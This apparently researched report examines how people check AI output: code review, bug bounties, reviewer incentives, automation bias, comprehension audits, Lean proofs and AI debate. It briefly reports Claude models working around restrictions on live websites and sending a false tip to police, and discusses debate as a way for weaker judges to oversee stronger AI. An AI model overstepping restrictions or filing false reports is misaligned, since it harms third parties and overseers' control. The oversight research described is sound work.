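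Bodkin and colleagues separately treated 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but fewer than 30% by spring 2026. In repositories active throughout that period, the share fell less, to about 40%. The researchers defined fleet accounts by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI. Some may run simple scripts that update version numbers, and those changes would need little review.

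These few accounts explain nearly all of the overall decline. According to the paper's monthly counts, people reviewed about 76% of all merged pull requests in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. Without the fleet accounts, the rate was 77% in both periods. Over roughly the same time, the fleet accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from under 5% to about 15%.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code they approved. The rate fell from about four comments per thousand lines in early 2024 to 1.8 by June 2026 for changes without detected AI use, and to 1.4 for changes with it. This is partly because changes became longer. The average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, so comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewers may have been reading less closely, or AI tools may have handled minor style issues before a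 person saw the code.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) also studied public code in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and found that human review of AI work was increasing. In mid-2025, more than half of merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for pull requests written by people. Early users seem to have trusted agents' work without checking it and then become more careful.

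Agarwal and colleagues report that whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on who counts as a reviewer. A developer who asks an agent to write code and then reads the result could be counted as a reviewer of the agent's work or as an author rereading their own. For finding faults, the distinction matters most when the developer misunderstood the task, because they are likely to overlook the same mistake in the agent's code.

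### What reviewers say about their work

Review records cannot show how closely anyone read the code, but researchers can ask the reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026 and interviewed 24 more. Of the developers who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. Some 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said they did so less often.

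Their answers also suggest why a check now takes more effort. Sixty per cent said they more often received changes that were too large, and 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change. One interviewee used to decide how closely to read a change based on the colleague's past work, but now felt obliged to check every change as carefully as an intern's code. Some things had improved, however. More respondents said that missing context in descriptions had become rarer than said it had become more common.

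Most respondents who used AI to help them review said it made their reviews better and faster. But developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because people with long queues are the most likely to turn to AI. The survey cannot confirm this explanation, because respondents answered only once and described the past from memory. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those annoyed about reviewing may have been more willing to respond.

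There is less evidence from other kinds of office work. Hardman's *The Illusion AI Productivity Gains* cites the software company Workday's January 2026 survey of 3,200 business leaders, which found that 85% of employees were saving one to seven hours a week with AI but losing nearly 40% of that time to rework, such as corrections and rewrites. These figures cover only the time spent repairing faults that people noticed, which is just part of the time verification takes, so an employee who never looked for faults would report no rework.

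### Much more code, slightly more software

If people must still review and test what AI writes, a large increase in code should produce a smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

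Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (small recorded changes to code). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions for others to use). The researchers also found that the number of new apps across four marketplaces had grown overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

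Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that comes after it. Suppose, for illustration, that code and human effort matter equally at the start. Output at that stage is then

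(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3),

with both quantities starting at 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

These human stages include review, choosing what to build and deciding when to publish it. The study did not measure how long people spent on each, so it cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from checking. More commits also do not necessarily mean more useful code. The results suggest that many organisations have not simply released the extra code to users. The company that He and colleagues studied kept merging most of its pull requests, partly by letting more of them skip human review.

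### False and true bug reports

Some organisations have to check work they did not commission. Many software projects invite anyone to report a security flaw, and some pay a "bug bounty" for real ones. AI has made it much easier to write a convincing report, but somebody on the project still has to check whether it is true.

The project that makes curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, has faced two floods of reports. In *The pressure*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes a shift from false AI-written reports to detailed and mostly serious ones, starting around March 2026.

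The bounty began in 2019 and paid researchers more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, over 15% of reports were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. According to CoClaw, which cites a July 2025 post by Stenberg, checking each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If one report in 20 is real, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for each real flaw it learns about, compared with 10 to 80 hours at the earlier rate of 15%.

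Stenberg tried asking people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to the news site LWN, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and Stenberg wrote soon afterwards that the flow had dropped substantially.

It is hard to know how much the money mattered. The project moved its reports to a different website at the same time, and Stenberg thought the move might explain part of the drop. Other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Node, had seen no similar increase in reports.

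The project went back to its old reporting website in March, still without a bounty. By late May it was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg wrote that their quality was "way higher than ever before". Willison (2026) describes the reports as credible and made with the help of AI. The team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project. The extra reports were improving the software, and the team had rated every flaw found in the past few years as low or medium in severity.

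Ending payments discourages people who send false reports for money, but it doesn't reduce the work that true reports create. The team still has to confirm each flaw, fix it, work out when it first appeared and publish a warning. Stenberg's preferred solution is for companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers.

Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme from 1 October 2026 because automated reports were overwhelming its reviewers, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). Google said that the "vast majority" were invalid. In the spring, it had tried the milder remedy of requiring better proof. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) says that rule came after reviewers received reports with invented accounts of how to trigger a flaw, as well as reports of real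 bugs that barely affected security.

Google made exceptions for particularly dangerous flaws and for attacks on the supply chain, where one compromised component can affect everyone who uses it. This fits the check-or-skip condition, because missing either would be very harmful. Reviewers still have to do some sorting, because people who want attention can describe any bug as dangerous.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, also stopped taking submissions in spring 2026. CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026) reports that 80% of its payments had gone to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. That division made sense when flaws were harder to find than to fix. If AI finds them faster than maintainers can repair them, shifting money to repairs would improve security more.

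Demanding better proof would not stop duplicate reports, because each one may be true. Two people who run similar AI tools on the same code may well find the same flaw, and neither can see the other's report because projects keep security reports private until they have dealt with them. The project then has to check the second report even though it adds no new information. Instead, a project could group similar reports automatically, or tell a reporter early on that somebody else had found the flaw.

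### Errors found late or not at all

Some mistakes by AI systems never enter a review queue, so people learn of them only by noticing the consequences. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

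One of the models had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay includes the time Anthropic took to notice the mistake and then tell the police, so slow checking may account for only part of it. But any delay lets mistakes accumulate. If a system made one such error a week and each took two months to discover, eight or nine would be undiscovered at any time.

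Counting the faults found in review can also give a misleading picture of quality. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty, and reviewers find 60% of the faults in the changes they check. If they review 89% of the changes, they find about 53 faults and miss 47. If they review only 68%, they find about 41 and miss 59, but a manager who counted only the faults found would think quality had improved.

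He and colleagues avoided this mistake by looking at what happened after changes were merged, but reverts and repairs also depend on somebody noticing a problem. To estimate how many faults remain, a company could ask two people to check the same changes independently. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The method assumes that one reviewer finding a fault doesn't affect whether the other finds it. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, so the true number is likely to be higher.

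## Why paid human checkers stop looking as AI errors become rarer

An organisation with enough reviewers for all its AI outputs would still have to get them to read carefully. Suppose an AI system gets 99% of its outputs right. A reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time, while one who reads closely and finds 60% of the faults is right 99.6% of the time. Both reviewers approve nearly every output, so their employer would have to recheck a great many approvals to tell the two apart.

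### The price of attention

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. They found that the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, careful people working with AI would get the best results, but this cost may lead a firm to limit its use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps its reviewers alert.

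Suppose a careful check takes a reviewer $5 worth of effort (c) and finds 60% of faults (d), and the employer pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct. If the AI's error rate is p, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by only p × d, so the bonus must be at least c ÷ (p × d) to make the effort worthwhile. That is $83 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and $8,333 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. At the lower error rate, the employer pays the bonus on almost every output, because almost every output was correct before the check. If an uncaught fault would cost $100,000, a check at that error rate is worth making, since it prevents $60 of expected loss for $5 of effort, but the bonus needed to motivate it is more than a hundred times the expected saving.

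*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay is linear in observed accuracy and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, expected pay per output must be at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C depends on how much effort the employer wants. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% therefore raises the minimum a hundredfold. Paying only for a random sample of outputs doesn't help. If the employer samples one output in ten, the reviewer is a tenth as likely to earn the bonus, so the bonus must be ten times as large.

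They also prove a weaker lower bound on pay for any rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for reaching a target. The reviewer's utility from the expected pay must be at least C × log(1/p), which still grows without limit as errors become rarer. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the same fall in the error rate from 10% to 0.1% triples the minimum expected pay. For a risk-averse reviewer whose utility is the square root of pay, the minimum rises ninefold. Actual schemes may cost more than these minimums.

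The results depend on pay never falling below zero. If the employer could fine reviewers $8,333 for a missed fault, the check would also be worthwhile at an error rate of 0.1%. A careful reviewer would still miss 40% of faults and expect to lose $3.33 per output in fines, so flat pay of $8.33 would cover both the fines and the effort. But few employees could afford the fine.

The proof of the weaker limit also requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer that knows the error rate can do better by paying for whole batches. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus of about $16,500 for a faultless batch of 1,000 outputs would make it worth the reviewer's while to check them all. The average cost is about $11 per output, roughly the same as for batches of ten at an error rate of 10%. But a careful reviewer would lose the whole bonus about a third of the time because of faults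 they missed. The employer would also have to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were right, which is what it hired the reviewer to do.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant a known AI error in a small random share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pay reviewers a bonus for correcting it. Data-labelling companies already test workers with "gold" questions whose answers they know. A worker who approves everything will still do well on these if the AI usually answers them correctly, but will fail every sentinel task.

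In the $5 example, if 5% of tasks are sentinels, the bonus must be at least $5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6), or about $167. The reviewer earns it on 3% of tasks, so the employer pays an average of $5 per task, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%. The employer must also pay to prepare the sentinels, and the reviewer spends 5% of their time on work nobody needs.

In the paper's model, reviewers choose how much effort to make. They stop at the point where

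s × u(b) × d′(e) = c′(e).

Here s is the share of sentinel tasks, u(b) is the reviewer's utility from the bonus b, d′(e) is the extra chance of finding a fault from slightly more effort, and c′(e) is the cost of that extra effort. The AI's error rate does not appear in the condition. If the chance of finding a fault equals the effort e, and effort costs e²/2, the condition becomes e = s × u(b). For example, with 5% sentinels and a bonus worth 16 units of utility, the reviewer chooses an effort of 0.8 and finds 80% of faults.

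An employer can make sentinels by altering the AI's correct answers or by reusing real mistakes that people caught in the past. Altered answers are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may look unlike the AI's usual mistakes. Past mistakes look natural, but the employer needs a stock of them. That stock also contains only mistakes that somebody noticed, so it is a poor test of whether reviewers would find subtler ones.

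If reviewers can recognise every sentinel, they have no reason to check anything else. If they can recognise only some, the scheme becomes more expensive. The bonus must rise from $167 to $833 if reviewers believe an ordinary-looking task has a 1% chance of being a sentinel rather than 5%. Yin and colleagues argue that unnatural errors do less harm when finding a fault takes much more work than fixing it, as in proofreading, because the reviewer must still read the whole text to find the fault.

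The researchers tested the method in simulations of data labelling. It needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to estimate public opinion from a US election survey with the same precision, and about 70% less in a study of proteins. It still did better when the simulated workers responded to bonuses only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the employer expected. The researchers have yet to test the method on people. It also requires the employer to know the right answer. A company could plant a false sales figure in a strategy memo, but it would struggle to come up with advice that was certain to be bad.

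### When reviewers trust the AI too much

These calculations assume that reviewers know how often the AI is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who may misjudge that rate. Each worker has limited capacity, so putting less effort into each project allows them to complete more projects. When workers judge the AI accurately, a better AI improves their total results. When they overrate it, they may cut their effort so much that a better AI makes the results worse. Underrating it only slows the improvement. An employer could therefore gain by telling reviewers the AI's actual error rate, although a very low rate would also give them less reason to look.

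Even people who are trying to find errors may be worse at it once they have seen the AI's answer. Psychologists call the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 breast X-rays to standard diagnostic categories with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of X-rays that the radiologists rated correctly.

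| Radiologists' experience | Correct AI suggestion | Wrong AI suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, but it may be smaller in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated. The radiologists also never rated the X-rays without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many they would have got right alone.

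*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with ten experienced readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who assessed 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that their gaze settled on points in these images less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the fall in detection, so less looking may be only part of the explanation.

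Readers sometimes did better even when the AI was wrong. When it flagged something harmless, the share of cases they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. But false alarms can take up time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no AI prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

Experience protects checkers more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3%. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

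These results don't show that doctors do worse with AI overall. The British study deliberately used difficult cases, and the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Suppose instead that an AI misses five cancers in every 100. If readers' detection of those five falls from 71% to 39%, they miss about 1.6 more. The AI would make up for this if it helped them find two more among the other 95. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane describes another study, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of specialists. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's. This protects against automation bias but gives up much of the time that AI could save.

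### Skill that fades without practice

An attentive reviewer also needs the skill to recognise a mistake, and may lose it by mostly approving AI work. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calculates the minimum share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant. The formula, which Bauer credits to Singh and colleagues, is

erosion rate ÷ (learning rate × p + erosion rate).

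The erosion rate measures how fast skill fades when people only approve, and the learning rate how fast they gain it from working through cases where the AI fails. For radiology, Bauer uses an erosion rate of 0.45, a learning rate of 0.40 and an AI failure rate of 10%. Radiologists must then work through 92% of cases themselves. For software, with a failure rate of 30%, the share is 75%. People must therefore do more of the work when the AI is better, which Bauer calls the "reliability paradox". If the failure rate in radiology fell to 1%, radiologists would have to do 99% of cases themselves, and the AI would save almost no work.

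The paradox depends on the assumption that people learn only from cases where the AI fails. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided probably gets useful practice even if the AI would have read it correctly. If every unaided reading taught as much as an AI failure does in the formula, the minimum share in radiology would be 53%, however reliable the AI became. Bauer also chose the rates to roughly match the size of effects in published research, so the percentages are only illustrative.

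There is some evidence that the loss of skill is real. Bauer cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the doctors started using AI for some procedures, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, and other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall.

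Some people never acquire the skill, which is a separate problem. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which AI takes over the simple tasks that junior staff used to learn from. Shen and Tamkin tested part of this in 2026 with randomised experiments on developers learning a new programming library. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the developers who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and did not work much faster on average. The experiments are good evidence about learning a new tool, but they did not follow anyone through the years it takes to become an expert. Firms may also train too few people, because a junior who becomes a good checker can leave for a competitor.

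Experts who check AI work may also help replace themselves, since their corrections can become training data. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". A file of corrected mistakes could supply realistic sentinel tasks or help train the next model to avoid those mistakes. Such training would make errors rarer and checkers' attention harder to pay for.

### Examining the people who approve

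Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether people understand the AI-assisted work they have approved. They designed the audits for companies developing the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code. An auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people who directed the work and accepted the results. These people remain responsible for the whole contribution even if AI agents did nearly all of it.

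The auditors study the work first, then call a meeting with too little notice for the team to catch up on what it never understood. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions. No single person has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, though the required depth varies.

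- The team needs deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves and the process that led to it.
- For the main findings and the analysis of results, good familiarity is enough.
- The team does not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field as a whole understands.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. An appeal does not lift this restriction. Repeated failures can suspend a unit's authority to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases.

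The audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding, and relatively few are needed for that. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, so auditors would also need to use warning signs to choose what to examine.

The test rewards understanding, so the incentive to pay attention need not weaken as AI errors become rarer. But a team could understand its design well enough to explain it and still have overlooked a flaw that a sentinel task would have tested for. Individuals may also have little incentive, because Bodkin and colleagues don't want a failure to lead to disciplinary action or a poor performance review. That makes people more willing to admit what they don't know, but it leaves most of the penalty with the company. The paper cites a 1996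 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, which suggests that having to explain one's work may itself be some incentive.

Nobody has tried comprehension audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit. They expect it to take another 150 hours of staff time, not counting the staff's work on training the auditors and arranging access. The auditors need the same scarce expertise as the people they examine. The pilot would test whether two auditors reach the same judgement at least 90% of the time. A failure in the pilot would not oblige the company to stop anything. If the auditors found no gaps, the researchers could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the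 audits had missed gaps in their understanding.

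## Making outputs cheaper to check: proofs, evidence and AI checkers

Organisations would no longer have to ration checking if technology made it take as little effort as producing the outputs. This has largely happened in parts of mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that experts would need months to read. In other fields, authors can attach evidence that shortens the reader's work, and AI systems can check one another. All of these methods still leave some checking to people, and they are more useful the less they leave.

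### Letting a small program read the proof

In November 2026, Anthropic published a 70-page proof that VP ≠ VNP, found and written by its Claude model. The problem had been open since 1979. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI published a proof using a different method less than four hours later.

The question concerns two sums calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid of 20 rows and 20 columns, each sum has more than two quintillion terms. A well-known shortcut finds the determinant in several thousand steps. The new theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the number of operations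 the permanent needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

Both proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which every step must follow by fixed rules from a definition, an axiom or an earlier step. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any breaks a rule. To prove that the square of an even number is even, for example, an author might write n as 2k, then rewrite n² as 4k² and 4k² as 2 × 2k². The kernel only has to confirm that the rules allow each rewriting. Because this check doesn't depend on who chose the steps or why, readers can rely on the proof without trusting the AI system that wrote it.

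Formal proofs are very long. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude's takes up about 73,000 lines in 324 files, and 新智元 puts OpenAI's at 440,000 lines. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version is called the "de Bruijn factor" (Fortnow, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, Computational Complexity, 2026). If a printed page holds 45 lines, the factor for Claude's proof is about 23. That length would be a serious burden for a human reader, but the kernel needs only computing time to check the proof.

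Most of the work in formal proofs used to be writing them. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a project to formalise a theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze, which took a community of volunteers about 18 months. AI agents can now write much of the code, so formal proofs take less work to produce, and checking them is as reliable as before.

The kernel itself could contain a mistake. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, notes that Lean has had a "soundness bug", a fault that could let a false proof through. But thousands of proofs depend on the same kernel, so it is worth examining very closely. People can also run an important proof through a second kernel that somebody else wrote.

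### Does the theorem say what people meant?

Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem states what its authors meant. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), William Gasarch considers this a more important concern than bugs in Lean. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals.

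Small differences between a formal statement and the intended claim can matter. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result is never below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem about subtraction could therefore be true in Lean and false in ordinary arithmetic. An author could also include an assumption that nothing satisfies. For example, it is easy to prove that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers.

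The VP ≠ VNP theorem has a trap of this kind. It covers every field, which is a number system that allows division by anything except zero. In some fields 1 + 1 = 0, so adding a number is the same as subtracting it. The permanent then equals the determinant and can be computed with the same shortcut, so a proof has to use a different sum. Anyone reading the formal statement should check that its definitions handle this case.

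Even so, Lean saves a lot of work. A reader has to understand the final statement and the definitions it relies on, but can skip the rest of the 73,000 lines. OpenAI's proof is six times as long, but the part people need to read could be just as short.

There is less evidence about how often formal statements are wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. The Xena post reports that three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence in Lean's favour, because if Lean code made no difference and the errors were unrelated, there would still be about a 17% chance that all three papers lacked it. The post recommends several tests for AI-written Lean code, but as of mid-November nobody had applied them systematically to OpenAI's papers.

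### Work that people can specify

Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, and software is probably its most promising use outside mathematics. A programmer specifies what a program must do, and an AI system writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The hard part is writing a complete specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items that went in.

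A specification is most useful when people can reuse it. Suppose it takes 100 hours to specify how a payroll system should calculate tax, and the specification saves five hours of checking whenever somebody changes the code. After 20 changes, it has saved as much time as it took to write. Writing a specification for a one-off script would rarely be worth the effort.

Even in mathematics, some obvious facts are hard to formalise. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a proof that depends on a computer being able to combine a few simple operations quickly. Fortnow had not thought this fact worth mentioning in an earlier account of the proof, but found it very complicated to express in Lean. According to an update to the post, OpenAI has since released a Lean proof of a related result, so this obstacle may not last.

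Lean could confirm the arithmetic in a strategy memo's forecasts, but even with better AI, nobody could write a formal definition of good advice that covers everything the board cares about. *NOVA* similarly contrasts three kinds of discovery. A proof assistant checks a formal proof almost perfectly, laboratory tests of a new molecule sometimes give wrong answers, and a scientific hypothesis may take years or new instruments to test.

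Catalini and colleagues point out that people can sometimes verify a result without specifying how to produce it or understanding how the AI system did so. They call this "easy verification" and give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. Proofs fit the description well, but protein folding is a less convincing example because confirming a predicted shape may take a laboratory experiment. They contrast this with "shaky verification", as when chemists could make the drug thalidomide before biologists could establish its long-term effects.

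### Evidence that travels with the output

Where formal proof is impossible, an author can still make the work easier to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* distinguishes between a scientific paper's novelty, significance and validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support its claims. Reviewers can often form a first impression of novelty and significance from the abstract, a figure and their knowledge of the field. Validity tends to take the most work because the reviewer must identify the claims, find the evidence for each, work out the author's unstated assumptions, and decide whether the evidence is good enough. The author knew how these fit together, but ordinary prose leaves much of that out.

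The paper proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the text, a diagram with boxes for claims, evidence and assumptions, and arrows showing which support which. For example, a paper might conclude that a drug prevents strokes because it lowers blood pressure and lower blood pressure prevents strokes. A statistician could check the box containing the trial data while a cardiologist checked the link between blood pressure and strokes, and neither would have to reconstruct the whole argument. A simple program could also flag any claim that the author had marked as supported but had not linked to any evidence.

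The idea comes from Lean projects, in which large groups, including non-experts, have used such diagrams to divide up a proof. Lean can verify each part of a proof, but people still have to judge whether the trial in the stroke paper was good enough.

An author can also hide the hardest part of an argument inside one large box of a blueprint, and an AI system can generate a plausible but false blueprint as easily as a false paper. A blueprint still commits the author to specific connections that a reader can challenge. The proposal comes with a working prototype, but nobody has shown that blueprints save reviewers time.

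Earlier attempts at structured publishing stalled largely because authors had to do the extra work and gained little from it. If an AI system can do that work, a blueprint could be worthwhile even for a memo with only one reader. But that reader would also need to check that the blueprint matched the memo.

Another kind of evidence concerns how an AI system produced its output. Catalini and colleagues suggest digital signatures and logs that reveal any later tampering. These could show which model wrote a memo, which files it opened and who approved the result. They would save an investigator a lot of time, but the memo can still contain bad advice even if the process was recorded perfectly.

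### What cheaper checking buys

*NOVA* provides a way to estimate how much cheaper checking would help. If a system checks everything it generates, the expected number of new discoveries is roughly

budget ÷ (cost of generating + cost of checking) × r × M,

where M is the chance that a candidate is both valid and new, and r is the chance that the checker accepts such a candidate. In the earlier example of a $1,000 budget, with candidates that cost $1 to generate and $19 to check, free generation raised the number of candidates only from 50 to 52. If better evidence instead reduced the cost of checking to $9, the same budget would pay for 100, so the expected number of discoveries would double.

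The calculation assumes that the cheaper check is just as accurate. Accuracy matters more as discoveries become rarer, because of what *NOVA* calls the "contamination trap". Suppose a checker accepts 90% of valid new results and 1% of invalid ones. At first, 10% of candidates are valid and new, 50% are invalid, and the rest repeat earlier discoveries. Out of every 1,000 candidates, the checker accepts 90 new discoveries and five invalid results, so about 5% of the additions are false. Once the system has found most of the easy results, suppose only 0.5% of candidates are valid and new and half are still invalid. Out of every 1,000 candidates, the checker now accepts an average of 4.5 new discoveries and five invalid results, so more than half of the additions are false even though the checker is as accurate as before.

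If developers train the system on every result it has accepted, the false ones can make similar mistakes more common. A checker that takes little effort to run and has a few weaknesses may therefore work well on routine material but poorly at the edge of what people know.

### How a weaker checker can judge a stronger producer

Checking an answer can take far less ability than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes a minute with a pencil. Similarly, confirming a fault in a program is easier once somebody has pointed it out. Confirming that a program has no faults is much harder, because the checker has to search all of it.

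Debate is a method for reducing that search. One AI system gives an answer, another argues against it, and a person or a weaker AI system judges between them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge may have to read. In the paper's simplest version of debate, the first debater writes out every step of a calculation. The second either accepts the calculation or points to one step that it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

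This works because an incorrect result must have a first incorrect step. Everything before that step is correct, so the judge can see that the step does not follow from its inputs. If the whole calculation is correct, the second debater has no faulty step to point to.

For a calculation with s simple logical steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. For about a million steps this comes to 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed step and three give its two inputs and its output. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit.

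The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge makes no mistakes when checking a single step. It also requires an argument that people can break into simple steps. A strategy memo might depend on the claim that a competitor will not cut its prices, and a judge could read that sentence and still not know whether it is true.

### Debate in experiments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate by asking people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might argue for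 either statement, did not help.

The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is far from reliable when guessing would have been right half the time. Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% but took more human time. Participants saw everything the debaters wrote, up to 600 words in total, so the experiment tested whether debate improves judgement, not whether it reduces reading as Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated.

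AI judges had mixed results in the same study. In one test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, but the fall could have been due to chance.

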